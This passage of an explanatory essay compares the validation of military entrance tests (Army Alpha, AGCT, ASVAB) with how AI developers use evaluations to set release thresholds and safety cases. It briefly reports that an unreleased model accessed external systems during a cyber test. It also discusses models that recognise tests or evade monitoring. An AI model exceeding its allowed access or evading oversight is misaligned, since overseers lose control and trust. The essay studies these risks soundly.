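Several people objected at the time. In a 1924 review of the book, Horace Mann Bond, director of education at Langston University, wrote that such tests had in many cases degenerated into "funds for propaganda" and urged black students to learn every detail of how they worked (quoted in Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions*). According to JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*, the anthropologist Franz Boas attacked Brigham's claim that Italian immigrants who had arrived twenty years earlier were much superior to recent ones.

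Even correct averages would have been a poor basis for choosing immigrants. By Brigham's own figures, about a quarter of native-born white soldiers scored below the average foreign-born soldier. Selecting immigrants by nationality would have turned away some able Italians and admitted some dull Englishmen. Brigham also had no evidence that the scores predicted how immigrants fared in American life.

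He withdrew the whole argument in 1930, when Congress had already been restricting immigration for nine years. In a short article called "Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups", he described his own study as "without foundation". He now thought that Alpha's subtests did not measure a single ability, so it made no sense to add up their scores and treat the total as interchangeable with a Beta or Stanford–Binet result, as the combined scale required. He also concluded that psychologists could not use the existing tests to compare national and racial groups, whose members had not had the same chance to learn the language of the test.

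### The Immigration Act of 1924

The Immigration Act of 1924 based each country's quota on the 1890 census, taken before most of the immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Brigham had complained that the existing quotas favoured the "Alpine" countries and called for immigration to be "not only restrictive but highly selective". In his foreword to Brigham's book, Yerkes wrote that Brigham had done a service to psychology, to sociology and "above all to our law-makers". Facing History's *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* argues that the book confirmed many people's prejudices and so helped to justify discrimination.

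Stephen Jay Gould thought the Army data strongly influenced Congress. An article in Behavioral Scientist also links the tests to the Immigration Act of 1924, through the alarm over "feeble-minded" recruits and the testimony of Harry Laughlin, a eugenicist who warned Congress about the pollution of the national stock.

Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein disputed Gould's account in 1983, in one of the criticisms that Warne and colleagues cite. They read the congressional record and reported that speakers hardly mentioned intelligence tests in the floor debates, that the committees called none of the leading testers as witnesses, and that the Act contains no reference to testing.

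The order of events also suggests that the tests were not decisive. When Brigham wrote, a quota law already limited immigration from each country to 3 per cent of the number of its nationals living in the United States in 1910. Eugenic proposals were older. In 1914, three years before they tested any recruits, Yerkes and Goddard both served on a committee that recommended segregating and sterilising people it considered defective. Congress would very probably have restricted immigration without Alpha and Beta.

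A smaller influence is harder to rule out. A congressman who had read in a magazine that science had proved Italians inferior could have felt more comfortable with his vote without citing Brigham in a speech, so the congressional record is unlikely to show this influence. But nobody can measure it from the fact that Brigham and Congress wanted similar things.

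## How the US military later validated its entrance test

When the Army began conscripting men again in 1940, its psychologists wrote a new group test instead of reusing Alpha and Beta. The Army General Classification Test (AGCT) had vocabulary questions, arithmetic problems and drawings of blocks to count, and more than nine million soldiers took it. *Behavioral Science in the Army* (Zeidner and Drucker, 1988) reports that these psychologists treated a score as a rough sign of how easily the Army could train a man, and did not claim to measure native ability.

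Training records could test that more modest claim, and the psychologists worked out several hundred correlations. These are a few of them:

| Trainees | Outcome | Number | Correlation with AGCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft warning | Grades in theory | 119 | 0.73 |
| Aircraft warning (the same trainees) | Grades in practical work | 119 | 0.26 |
| Motor mechanics | Course grades | 318 | 0.69 |
| Tank mechanics | Course grades | 237 | 0.33 |
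| Truck drivers | Ratings on a road test | 421 | 0.13 |
| Infantry officer candidates | Academic grades | 103 | 0.30 |
| Infantry officer candidates | Leadership ratings | 201 | 0.12 |

The AGCT predicted well how aircraft-warning trainees would do at theory, but poorly how they would do the work. It was of very little use for identifying who could drive a truck or lead a platoon. The psychologists could not follow men into combat during the war. The Army first sent a team of them to the front line in 1951, in Korea, to collect data on performance there.

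For decades afterwards, the armed services mostly checked their tests against training results because these were fairly reliable and easy to get. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), they typically set minimum scores so that at least 90 per cent of recruits would pass the regular training course. This is a reasonable aim, since every failure wastes a training place. But the courses relied heavily on written examinations, and people who do well on a written entrance test may also do well on these examinations without being any better at repairing an engine.

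### The scoring error of 1976

In 1976 all four services adopted the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) as their common entrance test. The Department of Defense had developed the battery in the late 1960s for high schools, to help pupils choose careers and to interest them in the military, so the services were also reusing a test for a new purpose. Four of its ten subtests, on vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and mathematics, make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), the score that matters most in deciding whether somebody may enlist.

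An AFQT score is a percentile. A score of 30 means that the applicant did better than about 30 per cent of a reference group, which in the 1970s was still the men who had served in 1944. For each new version of the test, psychologists must work out how many right answers correspond to each percentile. They made a mistake in the formula for the 1976 versions, which gave weak applicants scores that were too high. CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* puts the excess at 15 to 17 percentile points, so someone who belonged at the 14th percentile would have scored at about the 30th.

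The National Research Council counted about 250,000 people who joined the services between 1976 and 1980 and would not normally have qualified. CNA gives about 360,000. The two counts may have used different minimum scores, which varied between services and often changed. Close to 50 per cent of recruits in those years came from Category IV, the band from the 10th to the 30th percentile. Officials had believed the figure was about 20 per cent.

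An analyst named Sims found the error at CNA, a research centre that works for the Navy and the Marine Corps. The Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that the test could be so inaccurate and ordered further studies from testing companies, but these confirmed Sims's finding. Sims also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants, much as Binet had expected parents to do, and developed a way to identify them.

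When the Department of Defense told Congress about the scoring error in 1980, the committees briefly suspected, apparently wrongly, that the services had rigged the scores to meet their quotas. According to CNA, Congress then limited Category IV to 20 per cent of recruits and required those recruits to have high-school diplomas. It also wanted to know how the recruits who should have failed were doing in their jobs.

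The error let researchers observe people who had failing scores but were doing the job anyway, which they can almost never do. A 1981 Navy thesis, *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*, examined a sample of them. But the first attempts to answer Congress mainly showed that the link between ASVAB scores and satisfactory work was, in the National Research Council's words, "more assumed than empirically established".

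### New norms and a new criterion

The Department of Defense set new norms for the ASVAB by giving the test to a national sample of 9,173 people aged 18 to 23. Recruits in 1981 scored somewhat higher than this sample, which was reassuring, but norms could not show whether the recruits were able to do their jobs.

To find that out, the department started the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project in 1980 and planned to complete it in 1992. Official ASVAB's *Validity Information* calls the project the largest effort to validate the battery, and says Congress was already worried about the money spent on attracting high scorers.

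The researchers first defined good performance as proficiency, meaning whether people can carry out the tasks of their job, and left out how hard they try from day to day. Armies also care about effort and discipline, but the ASVAB was not designed to measure them. The study covered people in their first term of service who had spent at least six months in the job.

The services selected about 30 of their hundreds of enlisted jobs to study, and these employed more than a third of all first-term personnel. They wanted jobs that mattered militarily, had measurable tasks and employed enough people at a small number of bases. They also wanted enough women and members of minorities to compare groups, and a spread across the ASVAB's main aptitude areas. These choices were practical, but they left open how far the results applied to the other jobs, and the researchers had not resolved this by 1991.

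To choose the tasks for each of its nine jobs, the Army began with about 800 from its manuals and surveys. Three experts removed about half, either because first-term soldiers did not normally do them or because new equipment had made them obsolete. The research staff then dropped the rarer tasks, leaving 150. Fifteen more experts ranked these by importance in a European war, sorted them into groups of similar tasks and estimated how many soldiers in ten could do each one. The researchers used these judgments to choose 30 tasks for a written test of job knowledge, and about 15 of those for soldiers to perform. A panel of seven non-commissioned officers checked the selection for fairness.

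The National Research Council's committee would have preferred to draw tasks at random from each group, because only a random sample lets researchers calculate how far the result might differ from performance on the whole job. The services worried that a random draw could miss something essential and that commanders would not accept a test that looked arbitrary. Both concerns are reasonable, since a test of medics that left out the treatment of bleeding would be hard to defend, whatever its statistical merits.

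### Hands-on tests

Each hands-on test took between four and eight hours. The researchers divided each task into about 10 to 150 steps, and a trained observer marked each step as passed or failed. Naval machinist's mates took their test in a ship's engine room. In one task, an alarm signalled a loss of oil pressure, and the sailor had to check the standby pumps, trace the fault through the gauges and valves, correct it and report it. Because an observer cannot see someone read a gauge, the sailor touched it and said what he had found. Jet engine mechanics had to find the right page of the technical manual, as they would on the job, where they are not trusted to work from memory.

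The scorers needed training because many had been supervisors, and their instinct was to correct mistakes and show examinees how to do the task properly. It was also hard in early sessions to keep examinees from watching one another. The Marine Corps later tested its riflemen at 14 separate stations, seven indoors and seven in the field, with a limit of 30 minutes at each. The examiners changed stations from day to day to avoid getting bored.

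Because of this care, who scored the test made almost no difference to the result in the two services that measured it. Which tasks the test included mattered much more. Somebody who did well on one set of 15 tasks might have done noticeably worse on another, so even a full day of testing measured job performance imperfectly.

The Army tested 5,200 soldiers in its nine jobs at 14 sites in the United States and Europe, after trying out the measures on another 1,369. The Marine Corps tested more than 2,500 infantrymen, and the Air Force tested 1,493 airmen at 70 bases. The Navy had to test its 184 machinist's mates aboard 25 frigates. The project had cost almost $28 million by September 1989, and its managers expected to spend another $8 million.

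The National Research Council doubted that any other institution would repeat an effort on this scale, or that the military would do so soon. The services already had official lists of what each job involved, which made it easier for researchers and commanders to agree on the outcome. The services also employed thousands of people in the same few jobs and could order them to spend a day at a test site. AI developers have far fewer models to study than the Marines had riflemen. The services could wait years for an answer, and they kept using the ASVAB in the meantime.

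### Entrance scores and job performance

The researchers had AFQT scores and hands-on results for 23 jobs. The two were positively correlated in every job, with a median correlation of 0.26. The correlations ranged from 0.10 for air traffic controllers and jet engine mechanics to 0.49 for Marine machine-gunners.

How well the entrance test appeared to predict performance depended heavily on what the hands-on test included. For Marine riflemen, a general score from the ASVAB correlated at 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing grenades. Marine experts had decided that live fire should count for a quarter of the hands-on total. If they had given it half, the entrance test would have appeared less predictive, even with every rifleman's answers and performance unchanged.

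The Army and Marine Corps also compared the hands-on results with their written tests of job knowledge. In all 13 jobs with both measures, ASVAB scores predicted the written results better than the hands-on results, probably in part because the ASVAB and the written tests were both multiple-choice tests on paper. The written tests were much cheaper than the hands-on tests, and they were useful because their results correlated with hands-on performance, at 0.35 to 0.61 in the jobs studied. But *Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance*, a study of the Air Force jobs, concluded that none of the cheaper measures could replace the hands-on test.

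Ratings of how well soldiers did their work did worse, correlating only between 0.18 and 0.28 with how well they performed the tasks in the nine Army jobs. This is a reason to be cautious about the checks of 1918, which relied heavily on officers' opinions. Ratings could still be useful, since a sergeant may notice effort and leadership that a hands-on test misses.

The choice of criterion also changed the apparent gap between racial groups. Black personnel averaged 0.85 standard deviations below non-minority personnel on the AFQT and 0.78 below on the written job tests, but 0.36 below on the hands-on tests. The National Research Council warned that these data were limited. If the figures are roughly right, an AFQT cut-off excludes a larger share of black applicants than an equally selective cut-off on actual performance would.

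### Range restriction

All these correlations came from people the services had already accepted, because rejected applicants have no job results to compare with their test scores. Leaving these applicants out usually makes a test look less useful than it is, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose eight people apply for a job, and an all-knowing observer can see how each of them would perform:

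| Applicant | Test score | Job mark, if hired |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 70 |
| F | 60 | 50 |
| G | 70 | 60 |
| H | 80 | 80 |

Across all eight, the correlation is 0.86. The employer hires only E, F, G and H, and the correlation among those four is 0.40. The test was most useful for keeping out A, B, C and D, but the employer has no job marks for them and sees only that the test ranks the other four rather badly.

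Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would have been without the selection. If r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired, the usual correction is

corrected r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

In the example, u is about 2.05 and the corrected figure is 0.67, which is closer than 0.40 to the true value of 0.86 but still well below it. The formula assumes that performance rises with test scores along the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, for both the people hired and the people rejected. A real employer cannot check this assumption, because it has no performance data for the people it rejected.

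Range restriction may explain much of the difference in correlation between the two groups of mechanics who took the AGCT. The motor mechanics' scores had a standard deviation of 24.4, and the tank mechanics' only 11.3. Using the formula for range restriction to adjust for this difference in spread raises the tank mechanics' correlation from 0.33 to about 0.60, not far from the motor mechanics' 0.69.

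The Job Performance Measurement Project's researchers reported their results with and without a correction. These are five of the 23 jobs:

| Job | Correlation of AFQT with hands-on test | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller (Air Force) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Infantryman (Army) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Machine-gunner (Marine Corps) | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Precision measuring equipment specialist (Air Force) | 0.28 | 0.66 |
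| Radioman (Navy) | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Median of all 23 jobs | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The correction raised the median from 0.26 to 0.38. The machine-gunners and the equipment specialists both have a corrected figure of 0.66, but the specialists' figure is less trustworthy because more than half of it comes from the correction. The radiomen's figure fell, which can happen under the simple formula only if their scores were more widely spread than the comparison group's. The National Research Council was right to want both the corrected and uncorrected figures published.

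Performance differed considerably between groups even though the correlation was only 0.38. Among 7,093 people in the 23 jobs, those with the highest AFQT scores did slightly better on average in their first year than those with the lowest scores did after more than three years. The National Research Council concluded that the relationship was strong enough to justify using the ASVAB to set enlistment standards, but that it was still worth looking for additional tests because the relationship was modest.

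### Where to put the cut-off

The correlation still did not tell the services what score to require. The National Research Council gives a hypothetical example with a correlation of 0.40, close to the project's median:

| Test score | People | Unacceptable at the job | Adequate or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| Middle | 200 | 16 | 184 |
| High | 100 | 2 | 98 |

Suppose a service has 300 posts to fill. If it takes the first 300 applicants, about 49 of them will do unacceptable work. If it finds 400 applicants and rejects the 100 with the lowest scores, only 18 of those it takes will do unacceptable work, but it will also turn away 53 who would have been good enough. The better choice depends on the cost of finding another 100 applicants and how much damage a bad recruit does, so a cook and a missile technician with the same test results might reasonably face different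 cut-offs.

The minimum score had risen and fallen with the supply of men. In 1943, when the Army was short of soldiers, it accepted men from about the 5½th percentile upwards. A law of 1948 raised the minimum to the 13th percentile, and Congress lowered it to the 10th in 1951, during the Korean War. Some services later required scores as high as the 31st. Then in 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the services to take 100,000 men a year who would previously have failed. He hoped that service would help poor young men in their later careers, and some people also doubted that the tests predicted performance on the job.

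By the 1980s the services wanted money to attract high scorers, and Congress kept asking how high recruit quality needed to be. The Job Performance Measurement Project gave both sides better evidence. Officials had been setting standards mainly by informal negotiation. In 1990 the researchers began building models to estimate how changing the minimum score or the recruiting budget would affect performance and cost. An early run suggested, surprisingly, that the services should spend more on recruiting during a recession, because the extra high scorers would be worth more than they cost. The models were still under development in 1991, and the National Research Council expected officials to use them as an aid to judgment.

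The hands-on tests had a weakness for this purpose because the researchers had designed them to rank people and so left out tasks that nearly everyone would pass or nearly everyone would fail. Such a test can show that one mechanic is better than another without showing whether either is competent. The National Research Council's committee argued instead for a scale of job mastery, which would let officials see how many competent people a given cut-off would produce, though they would still have had to decide how many were enough.

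Recruiting pressure has continued to affect the intake. 19FortyFive quotes a finding that the Army and the Navy exceeded the legal limit on Category IV recruits and did not notify the congressional committees as the law requires. The military is now more explicit about what the scores are for. DTAC's *Appropriate Use of ASVAB Scores* (2026), an official note, lists three validated and approved uses, the first of which is selecting applicants by AFQT score. A companion note, DTAC's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Uses of ASVAB Scores* (2026), warns that tests can do significant harm when people use the scores for unintended purposes.

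## How AI developers turn evaluation results into release decisions

The American military has an official list of approved uses for its entrance test, but AI developers mostly write their own rules for how to act on test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published rules, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon. A company usually starts with a harm it fears and describes the level of ability in a model that would make the harm much more likely. It then chooses tests as proxies for that ability, gets the best performance it can out of the model and interprets the results. Finally, it decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and it reviews the decision as new evidence comes in.

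### From a feared harm to a test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect since July 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The other two thresholds cover AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them and AI that automates research.

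These thresholds are written in words and contain no test scores. They also need a baseline against which to measure "help". For CB-2, Anthropic gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its biological threshold. A fixed date is sensible because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, ten small improvements could all pass while their total effect became very large.

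Developers can't test whether a model helps people make biological weapons by letting them try, so they use substitutes. They ask the model questions about laboratory work, give it tasks involving harmless organisms, or run an uplift study, in which some people plan a project with the model's help and others without it. The military's researchers could watch a mechanic repair an engine, but an AI developer has to judge how well a good plan on paper predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

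### Elicitation and ruling out a threshold

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability, and a poor score may mean only that the tester did too little of it. Models often score higher when they reason step by step, use tools or make several attempts. Developers also often test versions without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

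The number of attempts alone can change a result completely. If a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1 and N = 10, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 0.65. The same model scores 10 per cent on a hard problem if the tester counts single attempts, or 65 per cent if one success in ten is enough. The higher figure is the right one if the person misusing the model could tell which of the ten answers was correct. A hacker often can, because the attack program either works or does not. Someone trying to grow a virus might need weeks in a laboratory to find out.

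Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models' capabilities was low. Its first policy had set aside 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation, and in 2024 it replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort a likely adversary would make. The new requirement is closer to what the company needs to know, but much harder for an outsider to check.

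Developers can easily clear weak models for release. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about viruses, it will not guide a beginner through a far harder project. But answering them all does not prove that a model can guide the beginner, who also needs manual skill and somewhere to work. An easy test can therefore rule out danger only while models fail it. Once they pass, the developer needs harder tests to establish whether they are dangerous, and these usually take longer and cost more.

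Anthropic's first policy also required a safety margin, so that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The company later admitted that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques, and it dropped the sixfold figure.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

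Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to basing decisions on test scores alone. The company specified evaluations in advance, and its board approved them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the prespecified tests. It said that they could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

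The company now has to make a positive case in writing about the risks. This case includes evaluation results, the safeguards, and anything else the company knows about the model's behaviour. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway.

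OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for automated tests that can be run often. A result above a warning level can lead to slower work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

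Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without added safeguards could do severe harm. Its early-warning evaluations are intended to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google judged that it had not reached the critical level, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a wider assessment that includes these tests and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

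| Developer | What a worrying score leads to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evidence in a written risk assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Closer study, then a recommendation on safeguards | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | An early warning and a fuller assessment | An internal governance body |

None of the three companies makes its decision based only on a score. The Army did much the same in 1918, when nobody could get an E from the group tests alone. Unlike the companies, though, the Army's psychologists had no product to sell. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. That criticism applies to some extent to all three companies.

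OpenAI's rules are also changing. In May 2026 it still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). During an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased model had accessed external systems. Unlike Yerkes's number series, the test itself had become dangerous, and the company paused its largest planned run of trial-and-error training.

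### Evaluations with a research past

Some of the tests behind these decisions were created for a different purpose. In 2024, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, published LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions, to measure how useful language models could be to working biologists. In some questions, the model reads a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and has to choose the change that would make the experiment work. In others, it has to interpret a figure or work with a DNA sequence.

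In 2025, Anthropic used parts of LAB-Bench as evidence about whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon. FutureHouse had intended a high score to indicate a good research assistant, but Anthropic treated it as a warning at its deployment gate. The questions are relevant to both uses, since someone who wants to grow a virus also has to get a procedure right. But a trained biologist knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, while Anthropic's threshold concerns beginners, who may not. LAB-Bench tests only the model, so it cannot show how much a beginner would gain from using it.

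Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to find bugs in widely used free software, not to test AI. It fed the programs huge numbers of malformed inputs and reported the crashes to the people who maintained them. Anthropic lists OSS-Fuzz among the cyber evaluations in its September 2026 system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The others include ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Firefox 147. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all of these evaluations.

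Tests that use real software are somewhat like the Army's trade tests, because finding a flaw is part of an attacker's actual work. But an attacker must usually also get into a network, avoid notice and do harm once inside, and the defenders may have repaired the flaw by then.

METR's software tasks had a safety purpose from early on. METR wanted to know how well AI agents could work without supervision, so it timed skilled people on a range of tasks and used those times to estimate the length of task a model could complete half the time. Researchers could use the results to track progress from one model to the next. Anthropic now cites METR's outside testing in support of its own pre-release risk assessments. Judging a single model requires different evidence from tracking a trend, because an error that affects every model equally may barely change the trend but still put one model on the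 wrong side of a threshold. How well such scores predict performance on real work is a separate question.

### The threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its "ASL-3" protections, which it had not used before. These include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who report ways round them, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help a beginner make a weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could. It had ruled this out for every earlier model.

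One piece of evidence was an uplift study in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent of the marks, while those who could also use a version of Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic reported this as a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in the plans.

The groups were small, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. The averages could range from 38 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.3, to 12 and 76 per cent, a ratio of more than 6. Both extremes are unlikely, but no sensible cut-off would have given a firm answer with a result this imprecise. The study also measured only written plans.

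Anthropic could act without knowing for certain whether Opus 4 was above the threshold because the two possible mistakes had very different consequences. Unneeded safeguards would block some legitimate biology questions and cost money, while releasing a model above the threshold with weaker safeguards might have done enormous damage. If this was a false block, it was a mild one, because the model still went on sale. The decision would have been much harder if the only alternative to weaker safeguards had been to keep the model off the market.

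OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). A developer that does this doesn't have to argue over every borderline score, but the threshold no longer distinguishes between new models, and the developer has to rely on its safeguards.

### One model with two kinds of access

In 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a large increase in its capabilities. It gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is specifically about cyberattacks, but the company can hold a model back even when no threshold requires it to. It added a sentence to the policy in April 2026 to make this clear.

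On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a later model under two names, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser ones and is available by application to organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research.

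In September, Anthropic had concluded that the previous version of this model had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2. It then had to decide whether version 5.2 had reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on one of the exercises. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two problems, either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the 16 people on the virus problem, and 14 of the 16 on the other, said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

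The model seemed to save a great deal of time, but no report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how new an idea was. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. This is reasonable because CB-2 concerns replacing a leading specialist from start to finish, and such a specialist would know which plans were feasible. The evidence that the model saved time is weaker than it looks because it consists of people's estimates of what would have happened without the model. A group that worked without it would have provided a better comparison.

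Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these documents, agreed with the decision about CB-2 but objected to the method. He wrote that the scores rise with every model and Anthropic then decides whether they have risen enough. He wanted to know what higher score would have changed the decision. If a company doesn't name that score in advance, it can always look at a result and decide that the threshold is a little higher. Anthropic has a point too, because a threshold chosen a year ago for a test that is now outdated would have been a poor guide. It could address both concerns by publishing, shortly before each round of tests, the results that would change its decision.

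Capability tests cannot justify giving Fable to everyone and Mythos only to approved organisations, because the two have the same capabilities. To justify that decision, Anthropic needs to know how hard it is to get round Fable's safeguards, and whether its checks on Mythos applicants keep out people who would misuse the model. The Army's psychologists tested soldiers to decide where to assign each man, whereas Anthropic tests the model and must then decide which customers can use Mythos.

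Some releases rely on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The company had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, which is the risk from a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. This shortcut is sensible for two closely related models, but it has the same weakness as checking Beta against the Stanford–Binet, because any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

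### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research differs from its biological ones and can be reached in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase.

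Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year. This is a much stronger condition than doubling each researcher's work, because twice the research effort may not double the progress.

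Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that the earlier version of this threshold had been crossed, and that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that factor measures the same thing as the policy does, a year of progress at 1.9 times the normal rate would mean growth of 9^1.9, or about 65-fold. That is just short of the threshold, while a factor of 3 would far exceed it.

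The system card of 9 November nevertheless treated the threshold as not met, a decision Mowshowitz thought was wrong. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Both statements can be true if the card was about what the current model had done and the filing was about what its successors would do. But somebody who read only the card would have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold. Acting on an expectation helps when progress is fast, because by the time a company has measured a doubling, it may be too late to prepare. Outsiders, though, can rerun a test more easily than they can check a company's forecast about its unreleased models.

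Crossing this threshold requires an outside review of Anthropic's next risk report if the public version leaves out important information, but it does not automatically stop a release. Anthropic also plans stronger security and complete records of its AI development work. It promises to delay development as needed only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is under control.

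Anthropic soon took further steps anyway. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that this period may get longer. The wait applies regardless of the model's evaluation scores, which makes it crude but much easier to check than a claim about the rate of progress.

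### Safety cases

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases and required reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before its release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Google DeepMind also uses them. According to ConductAtlas, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly.

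The section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument, with eight main claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known faults in their behaviour are unlikely to do much harm, and that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model tried to cause one. An evaluation score can support the claim about hidden capabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether the monitoring works.

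The strength of the argument depends on how its claims are combined. If it needed all eight to be true, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance, the argument would hold only 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, of the time. Backup claims make the argument stronger. If a dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a separate 10 per cent chance of evading the monitoring, it would get past both only 1 per cent of the time. The second calculation fails if the two risks are linked, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might also be good at noticing when it is being watched. In its report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

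A good safety case follows much of the guidance in the *Standards* on using test scores. It states how the results will be used and gives reasons to believe the evidence supports that use, so a critic can identify the step that fails. But a safety case is only as good as its evidence, and the company that writes it usually also decides whether it is good enough. Outside reviewers can help. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude itself, which provides a check on the reasoning but is hardly independent.

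### What the law requires

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The American laws mainly require developers to have such frameworks and be open about them.

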